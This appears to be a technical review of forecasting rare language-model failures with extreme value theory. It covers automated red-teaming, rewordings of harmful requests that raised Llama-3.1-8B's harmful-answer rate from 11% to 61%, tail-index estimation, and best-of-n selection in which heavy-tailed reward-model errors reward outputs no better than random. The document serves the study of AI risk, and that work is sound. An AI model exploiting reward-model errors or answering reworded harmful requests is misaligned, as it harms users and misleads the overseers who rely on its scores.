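A forecast need not be very accurate to help someone choose between two options. Jones and colleagues tested this on automated red-teaming, in which one model writes queries to find another's weaknesses. A tester could spend a fixed budget on either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers assumed that Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times more per query. The tester had to use a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries from each model to forecast which one would find the riskiest query within the budget.

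The forecasts picked the better generator 63% of the time. Always picking whichever generator was better more often would have been right 54% of the time, so the improvement is modest. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A wrong choice matters most in those cases, but they are also the easiest to forecast. Jones and colleagues count 223 settings, although the budgets, prices and test sizes they list allow at most 144 combinations. The settings share many queries, so they provide less evidence than 223 independent trials would.

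The forecasts were also slightly too high on average, and the overestimate grew as they extended further beyond the test. This complicates the comparison because the same budget buys 10 to 100 times as many Haiku queries, so the Haiku forecast has to extend further and will tend to be more inflated.

### Rewordings of the same requests

To test a different kind of prediction, Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, another language model, for 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Although the rewordings were not meant as jailbreaks, using the riskiest one for each request raised the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully at least once from 11% to 61%, in a sample of 100 requests with 100 outputs each.

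They estimated the elicitation probability of all 7,725 rewordings by importance sampling, then assigned 30% of them at random to a test set and 70% to a deployment set. For each threshold $\tau$, they took the share $F(\tau)$ of test queries with a probability of at most $\tau$ and predicted

$$\Pr(\text{worst-query risk} > \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The paper describes the resulting predictions as reliable and charts them, but gives no error figure. The method also fits no tail, so it can't predict beyond the test data. For any threshold $\tau$ above the risk of the riskiest test query, $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the predicted chance of exceeding the threshold is zero. But the riskiest of all 7,725 rewordings has a 70% chance of landing in the deployment set, and whenever it does, that set contains a query riskier than any in the test set, which the formula treats as impossible.

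The "unseen" queries were not very new either, because on average seven or eight rewordings of each request landed in the test set. The chance that a given request had none there is about 1 in 7,500. Keeping all the rewordings of a request on the same side of the split would have made the test harder. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times the size of the test set, so the experiment is weak evidence about forecasting over several orders of magnitude. It does show that such forecasts can use measured probabilities of harmful answers in general, not only those of fixed sentences.

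### Beyond the tested range

In the worst-query experiments, the largest deployment was 900 times the size of the smallest test. Forecasts from tests of 1,000 queries covered deployments at most 90 times larger. Jones and colleagues seem too optimistic in arguing that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six factors of ten, which on such a plot is about three times the distance they checked from tests of that size, and they found that errors grew with distance.

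They also did not test forecasts on deployment queries that differ in kind from the test queries. A random split of one generated pool is about the most favourable test a forecast can have. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri point out that the pattern may reflect how harmful the different prompts in a dataset are, more than how the model's outputs vary in a given situation. If so, success on 19 pools of generated queries is limited evidence about a pool of real ones, where people with different aims write in different ways.

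Natural traffic is difficult to use for this purpose because measuring the true answer takes so many resources. An OpenAI method estimates how often behaviours occur under prompts like those in deployment, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), it loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

No independent team appears to have repeated the misuse experiments. Schwarzer and Niekum came closest by applying the Gumbel-tail method to open models. They replaced the dangerous substances with a game in which the model must keep a password secret, because a proper replication would have required releasing potentially dangerous material. They also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and its forecasts of the worst case were too low for all eleven models.

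## Can the shape of the tail be read from test data?

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that the elicitation scores have a tail index ξ of zero. A forecaster could instead estimate ξ from the test data, which lets the fitted curve follow any bend in the data. Statisticians often do this for rainfall and wave heights.

The earlier worked example shows how much the forecast depends on the shape parameter ξ. In that example, one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and the score rises at that point by 0.30 per unit of $\log n$, which is the scale σ. If we change only ξ, the forecast for a million queries changes as follows.

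| ξ | Rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, in units of σ | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.0 | 21% |
| 0 | 6.9 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 61 | over 99.99% |

### Fitting the tail

To estimate ξ, the forecaster chooses a threshold $u$ and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses above it, usually by maximum likelihood.

Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the precision of this estimate. With $k$ exceedances and ξ above −0.5, its standard error is about

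$$\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

For ξ near zero, that comes to 0.32 with ten exceedances, 0.10 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. Even with 100, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the estimate. A forecaster who estimates ξ as zero would have to allow for values from −0.2 to 0.2, and a thousandfold extension would then add between 3.7 and 15 units of σ. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about 380 exceedances, which requires 38,000 test queries if the threshold keeps the top 1% of scores.

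Ten scores are therefore far too few to estimate ξ, which is a practical reason for the Gumbel-tail method to fix it at zero. But fixing ξ leaves this uncertainty out of the forecast without reducing it. The slope of the line is also uncertain. As a test grows, an estimate of the tail converges on the true tail only if the number of exceedances grows while their share of the test shrinks. The Gumbel-tail method always uses ten, so even if the tail is exactly exponential, the best possible estimate of its slope has a standard error of about a third of the slope, no matter how large the test is.

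Schwarzer and Niekum also find that their version of the method has some error even when the tail is exactly straight. Relative to the slope of the tail, the size of this error depends only on the number of scores in the fit and on how much larger the deployment is than the test. Any curvature in the tail adds a separate error.

### Choosing the threshold

Choosing a threshold involves the same compromise as choosing ten scores for the Gumbel-tail line. A low threshold biases the estimate, and a high one makes it noisier. For normal draws, ξ is zero in the limit, but the local value $h'(Q(n))$ is −0.27 at the one-in-10 level, −0.13 at one in 100 and −0.08 at one in 1,000. If a forecaster with 10,000 normal draws keeps the top 10%, she has 1,000 exceedances and a standard error below 0.03, so her estimate is precise but well below zero. If she keeps the top 0.1%, the bias is small, but she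 has only ten exceedances and a standard error of about 0.3.

To look for a compromise threshold, forecasters use a property of the generalized Pareto distribution. If it describes the excesses over $u$, it also describes the excesses over any higher threshold $v$, with the same ξ and a scale of $\sigma + \xi(v-u)$. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) identifies this stability as the basis for extrapolating beyond the observed records. The stability also implies that the estimates of ξ from all thresholds above a suitable $u$ should agree apart from noise. To check this, forecasters plot the estimates against the threshold and, according to *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011), typically choose the lowest threshold above which the estimates settle.

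These plots are hard to read. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so the estimates rise and fall together, and at high thresholds the confidence intervals are so wide that almost any value fits. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) adds that such plots give no objective way to judge whether a lower threshold would be worth some extra bias. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing the threshold and find none entirely satisfactory. They conclude that there is no "correct threshold", because in most data the ordinary values merge gradually into the tail.

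They compare the methods on 139 years of summer rainfall in the Italian city of Padua, with 3,311 wet days. One method keeps 663 days and gives a ξ of 0.08, while another keeps the wettest 100 and gives 0.24. The two fits give similar estimates of the rainfall that the city should exceed about once in 100 years, at 110 and 125 millimetres. This agreement is reassuring only for forecasts of this length, since the record itself is longer than 100 years. For rainfall exceeded once in 10,000 years, the same fits give about 220 and 400 millimetres. A forecast for a deployment far larger than the test is more like the 10,000-year forecast.

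### The Hill estimator

When the tail is a power law, there is a simpler way to estimate ξ. The logarithm of a power-law draw has an exponential tail, and the average excess over any high threshold is then ξ itself. Bruce Hill proposed in 1975 to estimate ξ by this average. If $X_{(1)}$ is the largest draw, $X_{(2)}$ the second largest and so on, the Hill estimator is

$$H_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}.$$

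For example, suppose the five largest draws are 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.1 times the sixth largest. The logarithms of these ratios average 0.50, which corresponds to a Pareto exponent of 2.

The Hill estimator's standard error is about $\xi/\sqrt{k}$, smaller than that of the maximum-likelihood estimate. However, the Hill estimator gives a positive number for any data, because every ratio in the formula is at least 1. For exponential draws, whose ξ is zero, it averages about 0.32 when using the top 10% and about 0.13 when using the top 0.1%. A positive Hill estimate is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail. Adding a constant to every draw also changes the estimate, although it does not change ξ.

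In the Padua data, methods based on the Hill estimator and its relatives put ξ between 0.20 and 0.51, and the 100-year rainfall between 48 and 348 millimetres. The 48-millimetre estimate can't be right, since the city had more rain than that on about 45 days in the record.

A plot of $H_k$ against $k$ should level off if the tail is a power law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used such plots on reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. For one set of outputs the estimates never leveled off, which the paper took as a lack of evidence for a heavy tail.

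### Four models and a toxicity classifier

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) is the most careful attempt to estimate ξ for language models. Two models can have the same average toxicity, both overall and over their worst tenth of outputs, while one has a heavier tail and so produces worse extremes. Zhou examined whether estimates of ξ could reveal this difference.

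The experiment used four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12B). Each model wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 opening passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set. An automatic classifier, Detoxify, scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. These scores measure how bad single outputs are, not a query's elicitation probability, but the statistical problem is the same.

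Before the full runs, Zhou fixed a set of conditions, or "gates", that a comparison between two models had to meet:

- The two models' average scores, and their averages over the worst tenth, are equal within set tolerances.
- Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
- Each model's excesses pass the Anderson–Darling test, which checks how well the generalized Pareto distribution fits.
- Neither model's estimate of ξ changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves by two percentage points in either direction.

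A pair that met all of these conditions would count as different in tail shape only if the two estimates of ξ differed by more than 0.10 and their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap.

Zhou also worked out how much data such a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta\xi$ with an ordinary 5% test, each model needs at least

$$k = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}$$

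exceedances. For ξ near zero and a difference of 0.10, that is about 1,570, or 31,400 prompts with a threshold at the top 5%. A difference of 0.05 takes four times as many.

In a pilot with only 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared Qwen with a copy whose inputs were disturbed with random noise. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 without the noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28, and both fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009. Zhou presents the pilot as a false positive that someone might have published, but the warning signs were fairly clear. The top 5% contained only 100 exceedances, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.26, and the two confidence intervals overlapped widely.

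### Probability and logit scales

With the full 30,000 prompts and a threshold at the top 5%, the estimates of ξ for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails. Three of the four fits failed the Anderson–Darling test. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold to the top 1% changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01. At that higher threshold, 14% of the model's exceedances had scores above 0.9, near the upper limit of 1.

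Zhou then converted every score $s$ to the logit scale, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which has no upper or lower limit. With a threshold at the top 1%, all four fits passed.

| Model | ξ on the probability scale, top 5% | ξ on the logit scale, top 1% | 95% interval on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 | −0.23 to 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
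| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.09 |

The two columns of estimates use different thresholds as well as different scales, so the change of scale may not explain the whole drop. The goodness-of-fit test is also easier to pass at the top 1%, where each model has only 300 exceedances instead of 1,500.

Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, with ξ about zero. That is reasonable for Qwen, but the interval for Mistral-Nemo excludes zero. Mistral-Nemo's tail could still have a Gumbel limit, since normal draws also give negative estimates of ξ at finite thresholds. The difference would matter for a forecast, because extending it to a thousand times as many outputs raises the predicted extreme by 4.0σ if ξ is −0.18 and by 6.9σ if ξ is zero.

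### A result at only one threshold

Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. One pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, appeared to differ at the top 3%. Their estimates were 0.14 apart, the intervals didn't overlap, and every condition except stability held. No pair qualified at the other four thresholds. A researcher who reported only the best of the 30 comparisons would have had a positive result.

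The stability condition ruled it out. Zhou writes that Qwen's estimates at the top 5% and the top 1% both differed from the top 3% estimate by more than 0.05. The claim about the top 1% can't be right, because the published estimates are 0.008 at the top 3% and −0.004 at the top 1%, a difference of 0.012. A failure at the top 5% would still be enough to reject the pair.

The final comparison used the top 1%. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had averages similar enough to qualify, and their estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. Zhou therefore rejected the hypothesis that ξ can distinguish models with similar averages.

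This comparison was too small to settle the question. Zhou acknowledges choosing the top 1% after seeing the data. At that threshold, each model has about 300 exceedances, below the minimum of 500 that Zhou had set. By the formula above, 300 exceedances give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.23. Half of the stability check was also impossible, because raising the threshold by two percentage points from the top 1% would put it beyond the end of the data.

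Zhou's simulations support the same conclusion. With 500 exceedances per model, the decision rule detected a true difference of 0.20 in 61% of pairs, so it would probably do worse with 300. It produced few false positives, reporting a difference in at most 4% of pairs that had none. But because it often misses small differences, a negative result is only weak evidence against one.

### A second way of scoring

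To test whether the problem was specific to Detoxify, Zhou scored the same outputs by how improbable their words were under Qwen2.5-3B, using the average negative log probability per token. This score has no upper limit, so outputs can't cluster near one. The generalized Pareto distribution still failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds Zhou reports.

This is probably because the tail was a mixture of several kinds of unusual text, each with its own distribution. The highest-scoring outputs included web-page code, a stray end-of-text marker and unnatural lists of instructions. A change of scale would not turn such a mixture into one smooth curve. Harmful queries might form a similar mixture if different jailbreaks work in different ways.

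Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint with one set of prompts, four models and two scoring methods. These few examples are enough to show that estimates of ξ from real model outputs can be badly wrong even when a standard test accepts the fit. They can't establish that language models generally have light tails, or that models never differ in tail shape. Zhou also points out that the protocol has yet to confirm a true difference in tail shape on real data, so nobody knows how often it would miss one.

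### How the scale determines the tail type

Zhou calls the logit estimates the "true tail shape", but the type of a tail always depends on the scale of measurement. The elicitation scores of Jones and colleagues show this exactly. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$. Since $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, we have $e^{-\psi} = -\log p$. With $\lambda = -a$, the chance that a random query has an elicitation probability above $p$ is therefore

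$$S(p) = e^{b}\,(-\log p)^{\lambda} \approx e^{b}\,(1-p)^{\lambda} \quad \text{for } p \text{ near } 1.$$

This is a power of the distance to the upper limit of 1, which is the condition for a Weibull limit with $\xi = -1/\lambda$. A straight line in ψ therefore means that $p$ has a bounded tail that ends at exactly 1. In the worked forecast, λ is 3.32, and the same queries have a different ξ on each scale:

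| Scale | Tail | ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, $p$ | ends at 1 | −0.30 |
| Elicitation score, ψ | exponential | 0 |
| Logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | exponential | 0 |
| Odds, $\frac{p}{1-p}$ | power law | 0.30 |

These are limits, which a small test would not show. On the probability scale, the local tail index in this example is

$$h'(p) = \frac{-\log p - 1}{\lambda}.$$

It is 3.9 when $p$ is one in a million and 1.8 when $p$ is one in a thousand. It falls to zero only when $p$ reaches 37%, and it approaches −0.30 as $p$ nears 1. So a forecaster who fitted the raw probabilities in the test would find an extremely heavy tail, even though a probability can never exceed 1.

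Something similar probably explains Zhou's high estimates on the probability scale. Most of the toxicity scores were very small, and a small probability is nearly $e$ raised to the power of its logit, which turns an exponential tail in the logits into a power law in the probabilities. A positive ξ may describe the scores well in that range, but the fit would not hold near 1. Zhou attributes the high estimates to scores crowding against the upper limit, but crowding pushes the estimate towards −1, as Zhou proves and as happened with Mistral-Nemo at the top 1%.

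### When the probabilities stop short of 1

If a safeguard caps every elicitation probability below 1, the straight-line forecast will eventually overestimate risk. An example shows how soon this can happen. Suppose a developer adds a filter to the model in the worked forecast. The filter blocks four out of five harmful outputs at random, regardless of the query, so every elicitation probability falls to a fifth of its old value and none can exceed 20%. The developer tests the filtered model and draws a line in ψ through the new values at one query in 100 and one in 1,000.

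| Queries in deployment | Forecast from the line | Actual $Q_p(n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% | 8.4% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 79% | 18% |

The test would give almost no warning. Between one in 100 and one in 1,000, the true curve departs from the line by only about 1% of the range of scores. On the ψ scale, the local tail index at one in 100 is −0.03. Distinguishing this from zero would take thousands of exceedances, which would require a test of several hundred thousand queries. A developer who knows how the filter works could do much better by forecasting the unfiltered probabilities and dividing them by five.

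Forecasts can also be too low because the test misses a rare group of high-risk queries, which Schwarzer and Niekum treat as a separate source of error. A group that makes up one query in 100,000 is absent from 99% of tests with 1,000 queries, but a deployment of a million queries contains about ten from that group. If the test contains none of the group's queries, no choice of threshold or stability plot can reveal it.

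## What changes when the tail is heavy?

The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the probability that an output shows a behaviour, which can't exceed 1, but the harm an output does has no such limit. Two outputs can both count as failures when one wastes ten minutes of a user's time and the other deletes a company's customer database. Harm, cost and length may follow a power law over a wide range. If they do, the number of failures is a poor guide to the damage.

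Suppose that each failure causes at least one unit of harm and that harm has a Pareto tail, $S(x) = x^{-\alpha}$. A deployment of $n$ queries with an average failure rate of $q$ has about $nq$ failures, so the worst of them typically causes harm of about

$$(nq)^{1/\alpha}.$$

A billion queries with one failure per million produce 1,000 failures. The worst of them typically causes about 32 units of harm if $\alpha = 2$ and about a million if $\alpha = 0.5$. A safeguard that halves the failure rate lowers the typical worst harm by 29% in the first case and by 75% in the second, provided it stops failures at random. If it stops only minor failures, the worst harm stays the same.

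### When one draw dominates the total

The mean of this Pareto distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ when $\alpha$ is above 1, and infinite when $\alpha$ is 1 or below. When the mean is infinite, the average of a sample never settles as more draws are added, because sooner or later a draw is large enough to raise it again.

For $\alpha$ below 1, the largest draw is comparable to all the others put together. Donald Darling proved in 1952 that, as the number of draws grows,

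$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{total}}{\text{largest}}\right] \to \frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

which is 2 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 10 for $\alpha = 0.9$. A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. If the largest draw is $M$, the others are random draws below $M$, and their average is about $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}M^{1-\alpha}$. Adding up $n$ of them and dividing by $M$ gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\; n M^{-\alpha}.$$

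The factor $nM^{-\alpha}$ is $nS(M)$, which averages about 1. So the other draws add about $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to the ratio on average, and the largest draw adds 1, for a total of about $1/(1-\alpha)$.

| $\alpha$ | Mean | Typical largest of a million | Largest as a share of the total | Share of the mean from draws rarer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 100 | 0.007% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 3% |
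| 1.5 | 3 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 100,000 | 2% | 32% |
| 0.5 | infinite | $10^{12}$ | at least half, on average | – |

The last column matters most for testing. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the mean is finite, but almost a third of it comes from draws so large that a test of 1,000 will probably contain at most one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the sample average grows in proportion to the number of draws, so the average of a million draws is typically a thousand times larger than the average of 1,000.

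The past maximum is also a poor guide. The chance that the next draw breaks the record of the previous $m$ is $1/(m+1)$ for every continuous distribution, heavy-tailed or not. But when a Pareto draw breaks the record, the new record is at least ten times the old one with probability $10^{-\alpha}$, which is 32% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1% for $\alpha = 2$. For an exponential distribution, if the old record is typical for 1,000 draws, that probability is about one in $10^{27}$.

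### What a cap does

In practice every quantity has some limit. A company can lose only what it owns, and software stops a language model when its output reaches a set number of tokens. Replacing every value above a cap $B$ with $B$ makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the cap. For $\alpha = 0.5$ it is $2\sqrt{B} - 1$, which is 199 for a cap of 10,000 and 1,999 for a cap of a million. Raising the cap a hundredfold therefore raises the mean about tenfold, although most draws don't change.

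The cap $B$ has little effect on the largest draw until $Q(n)$ reaches it, at about $n = B^\alpha$. With a cap of a million and $\alpha = 0.5$, that takes only 1,000 draws. After that, the largest draw is usually $B$, so it stops growing.

Capped data also need different statistics. An output that stopped at the token limit would have been at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer. Treating $B$ as its true length pushes the fitted $\xi$ towards −1, as crowding near 1 did with Mistral-Nemo's toxicity scores. The usual remedy is to give each capped output the probability of reaching $B$ instead of the density at $B$. For a Pareto tail above a threshold $u$, the maximum-likelihood estimate becomes

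$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{number of draws between } u \text{ and } B}{\sum \log\big(\min(x_i, B)/u\big)},$$

where the sum runs over all draws above $u$, including the capped ones.

A cap on one quantity doesn't limit the others. A token limit caps the length and price of one output. But a short output can do as much harm as a long one, and an agent (a program that uses a model to do a task in many steps) can call the model hundreds of times.

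### Response lengths

Length is the easiest of these quantities to measure. In *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) fitted the generalized extreme value distribution, which includes all three limits, to the lengths of 14,301 GPT-4o answers to factual questions. They call the result "Weibull-type" and infer that response lengths have an upper bound, but this is inconsistent with their own numbers.

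Jiao and colleagues made a sign error. They fitted the distribution with SciPy, a software library whose shape parameter $c$ is $-\xi$. SciPy's *Generalized Extreme Value Distribution* notes that other sources use the opposite sign, and that a negative $c$ gives a distribution with a lower limit and no upper limit. The fitted $c$ was about −0.41, so $\xi$ is about +0.41, which gives a Fréchet distribution with $\alpha$ of about 2.4. Putting the wrong sign into the formula for the upper limit gives the maximum lengths of 58 to 61 words that they report, but the longest answers they observed had 580 to 759 words.

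They also conclude that tails get heavier at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. A more negative $c$ does mean a heavier tail, but the evidence for this effect of temperature is very weak. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7, $c$ stayed at −0.411 for ordinary questions. For questions that began with "As previously stated," it moved from −0.355 to −0.361, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

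The separate fits to the longest answers are more informative about the tail. The estimate of $\xi$ was 0.36 from the longest 5% of answers and 0.18 from the longest 3%. For the longest of a million answers, the first fit predicts roughly 7,000 words and the second roughly 2,400. Jiao and colleagues adopted the first fit, which implies that about four answers in the sample should have been longer than 680 words, but none was. The tail is probably heavier than exponential, but the data don't determine $\xi$.

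*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) examined 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Exponentially distributed lengths are a useful comparison because their tail isn't heavy.

| Within one prompt | Observed | Exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total length in the longest 10% of responses | 35.7% | 33.0% |
| 90th percentile divided by the median | 4.62 | 3.3 |
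| 99th percentile divided by the median | 10.77 | 6.6 |

The lengths are only moderately more spread out than an exponential distribution, and a few unusual prompts could account for much of the difference in the average ratios.

The paper gives a reason to expect a power law in response length. Suppose each response has a probability of ending that is constant from token to token but varies between responses. The calculation used for the clean share then applies, with "no end yet" in place of "no failure yet", and the chance that a response is still running after $r$ tokens falls as $r^{-\alpha}$. Real responses don't have a constant chance of ending, so this is more a plausible mechanism than a proof.

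The paper's preferred fit, the log-t distribution, has a different tail from the one the paper derives. The logarithm of the length follows Student's t distribution with 3.5 degrees of freedom, so the survival function falls only as $(\log x)^{-3.5}$, more slowly than any power law, and the mean is infinite. The scheduler gets a finite expected length only because it caps the distribution at the token limit. The log-t passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for 90.6% of prompts, compared with 60.3% for the lognormal. But that test is most sensitive in the middle of the data, and 100 responses contain one value from the top 1%.

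### Agent costs and losses

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. The most expensive run of a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but the ratio could reach 30. The expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and were no more accurate than runs of medium cost.

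Token use has been described as heavy-tailed, which may well be right, but the four runs per problem behind that description are too few to show the shape of a tail. The way agents work gives one reason to expect heavy tails. At each step the model rereads the whole history, so if every step adds about the same amount of text, the tokens processed grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. Squaring a quantity halves its Pareto exponent. If the number of steps had an exponent of 2, the token count would have an exponent of 1 and, unless the developer limited steps or spending, an infinite mean.

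Ordinary costs are easier to forecast than extreme ones. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a single trial run costing eleven cents predicts an agent's spending on a task, across different descriptions of that task, with a typical error of about 36%, compared with 161% without a trial run. The typical error doesn't show how much the one run in 10,000 that gets stuck in a loop will cost.

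The data on harm are much worse, and there appears to be no public data set that puts comparable loss figures on enough AI incidents to estimate a tail index. Small losses rarely become public, and many kinds of harm have no agreed monetary value. Even a good data set would need about 100 large, independent losses to estimate an $\alpha$ near 1 to within 0.2 either way, which is still not precise enough to tell whether the mean is finite. Insurers and regulators who need an estimate today have to choose the tail by judgement. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* offers a simple calculator for this, which joins a normal distribution to a Pareto tail at a point the user picks. The calculator makes the assumption about the tail explicit, but the accuracy of its forecast of the maximum depends on that guess.

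### Selecting the highest score

Developers also select the largest draw on purpose. In best-of-$n$ selection, a model writes $n$ outputs for one query, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring output. Write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the output's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. A larger $n$ gives a higher top score, which may come from a high $V$ or a high $X$.

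*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that selection can become useless in the limit. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem has these conditions:

- $V$ and $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one error does. Despite the name, such tails are heavier than exponential.
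- The tail of $V$ is lighter than that of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$. Precisely, $t^p \Pr(V > t)/\Pr(X > t) \to 0$ for some $p > 1$.

Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

An enormous score is almost always due to the error alone. Since the error is independent of $V$, an output with such a score is on average no better than a random one. The theorem is about outputs that score above a fixed threshold, but it also applies to best-of-$n$, because the winner is distributed like a random output that scores above the runner-up, and the runner-up's score rises with $n$.

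The result reverses when the error is light-tailed. If $\Pr(X > t+1)/\Pr(X > t) \to 0$ and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the score rises. For example, if $V$ and $X$ are both normal with mean zero and the same spread, the expected true value is half the score.

A hypothetical example shows the difference when the true value is bounded. Half of a model's answers are right ($V = 1$) and half are wrong ($V = 0$), and the reward model scores each answer as $V$ plus an independent error. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer with a given score is right.

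| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and the t distribution has power-law tails. With t-distributed error, the top score is typically about 10 among 1,000 answers and about 100 among a million, so a user who requests a million answers gets a top-scoring answer that is barely better than a coin toss.

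Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general rule for bounded true values and independent errors. Let $\lambda$ be the slope that minus the log of the error's density approaches far out in the tail. The expected true value of the winner tends to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V e^{\lambda V}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda V}]}.$$

For normal errors, $\lambda$ is infinite and the winner approaches the best possible value. For power-law and lognormal errors, $\lambda$ is zero and the winner's value approaches the plain average. The Laplace error in the table has $\lambda = 1$, which gives $e/(1+e)$, or 73%.

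### How many outputs before selection backfires?

A developer can't use a limit theorem alone to determine whether 100 outputs are too many. In simulations with up to 512 outputs, Gui and colleagues found that the winner's true value peaked and then declined when errors followed a t-distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true value was still rising at 512 outputs, although by the same theorem it must eventually fall.

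Results from a small pool of outputs can't rule out a fall in true value as the pool grows. If two reward models differ only in how they treat the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, the expected true values $V$ under best-of-$n$ differ by at most $n\delta$ times the range of $V$. A defect in the top 0.01% of scores can therefore change the accuracy of best-of-100 by at most one percentage point, but it almost entirely determines the accuracy of best-of-100,000.

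Selection can also backfire without any power law. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right answers with normally distributed scores of mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers with a lower mean $\mu_w$ but a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Setting the typical maxima of the two groups equal,

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n},$$

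gives the number of outputs at which the best-scoring wrong answer catches up:

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The formula gives a rough scale, not the exact peak, and it is extremely sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, $n^*$ is about 260 when the standard deviations differ by 0.3 and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2.

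In this example the size of the error depends on whether the answer is right, so the independence condition fails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a starker case, in which $V$ is normally distributed and the reward model makes normally distributed errors on mediocre outputs but none on very good or very bad ones. Extreme scores then come only from mediocre outputs, and selection achieves nothing in the limit, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are largest for bad outputs, the highest-scoring output can be worse than one chosen at random.

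### Measurements of reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models to see whether heavy tails occur in practice. A model based on Pythia-1.4B scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling-7B scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because one outlier might indicate a heavy tail. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found some, but a language model would almost never write them, and their scores were only about 2 points above average.

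These measurements are of the score $U$ because nobody can observe the error $X$ separately. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed. Zhou considers the finding consistent with the light tails in the toxicity scores, but notes that the experiment did not include fitting a generalized Pareto distribution or checking whether the estimates were stable across thresholds.

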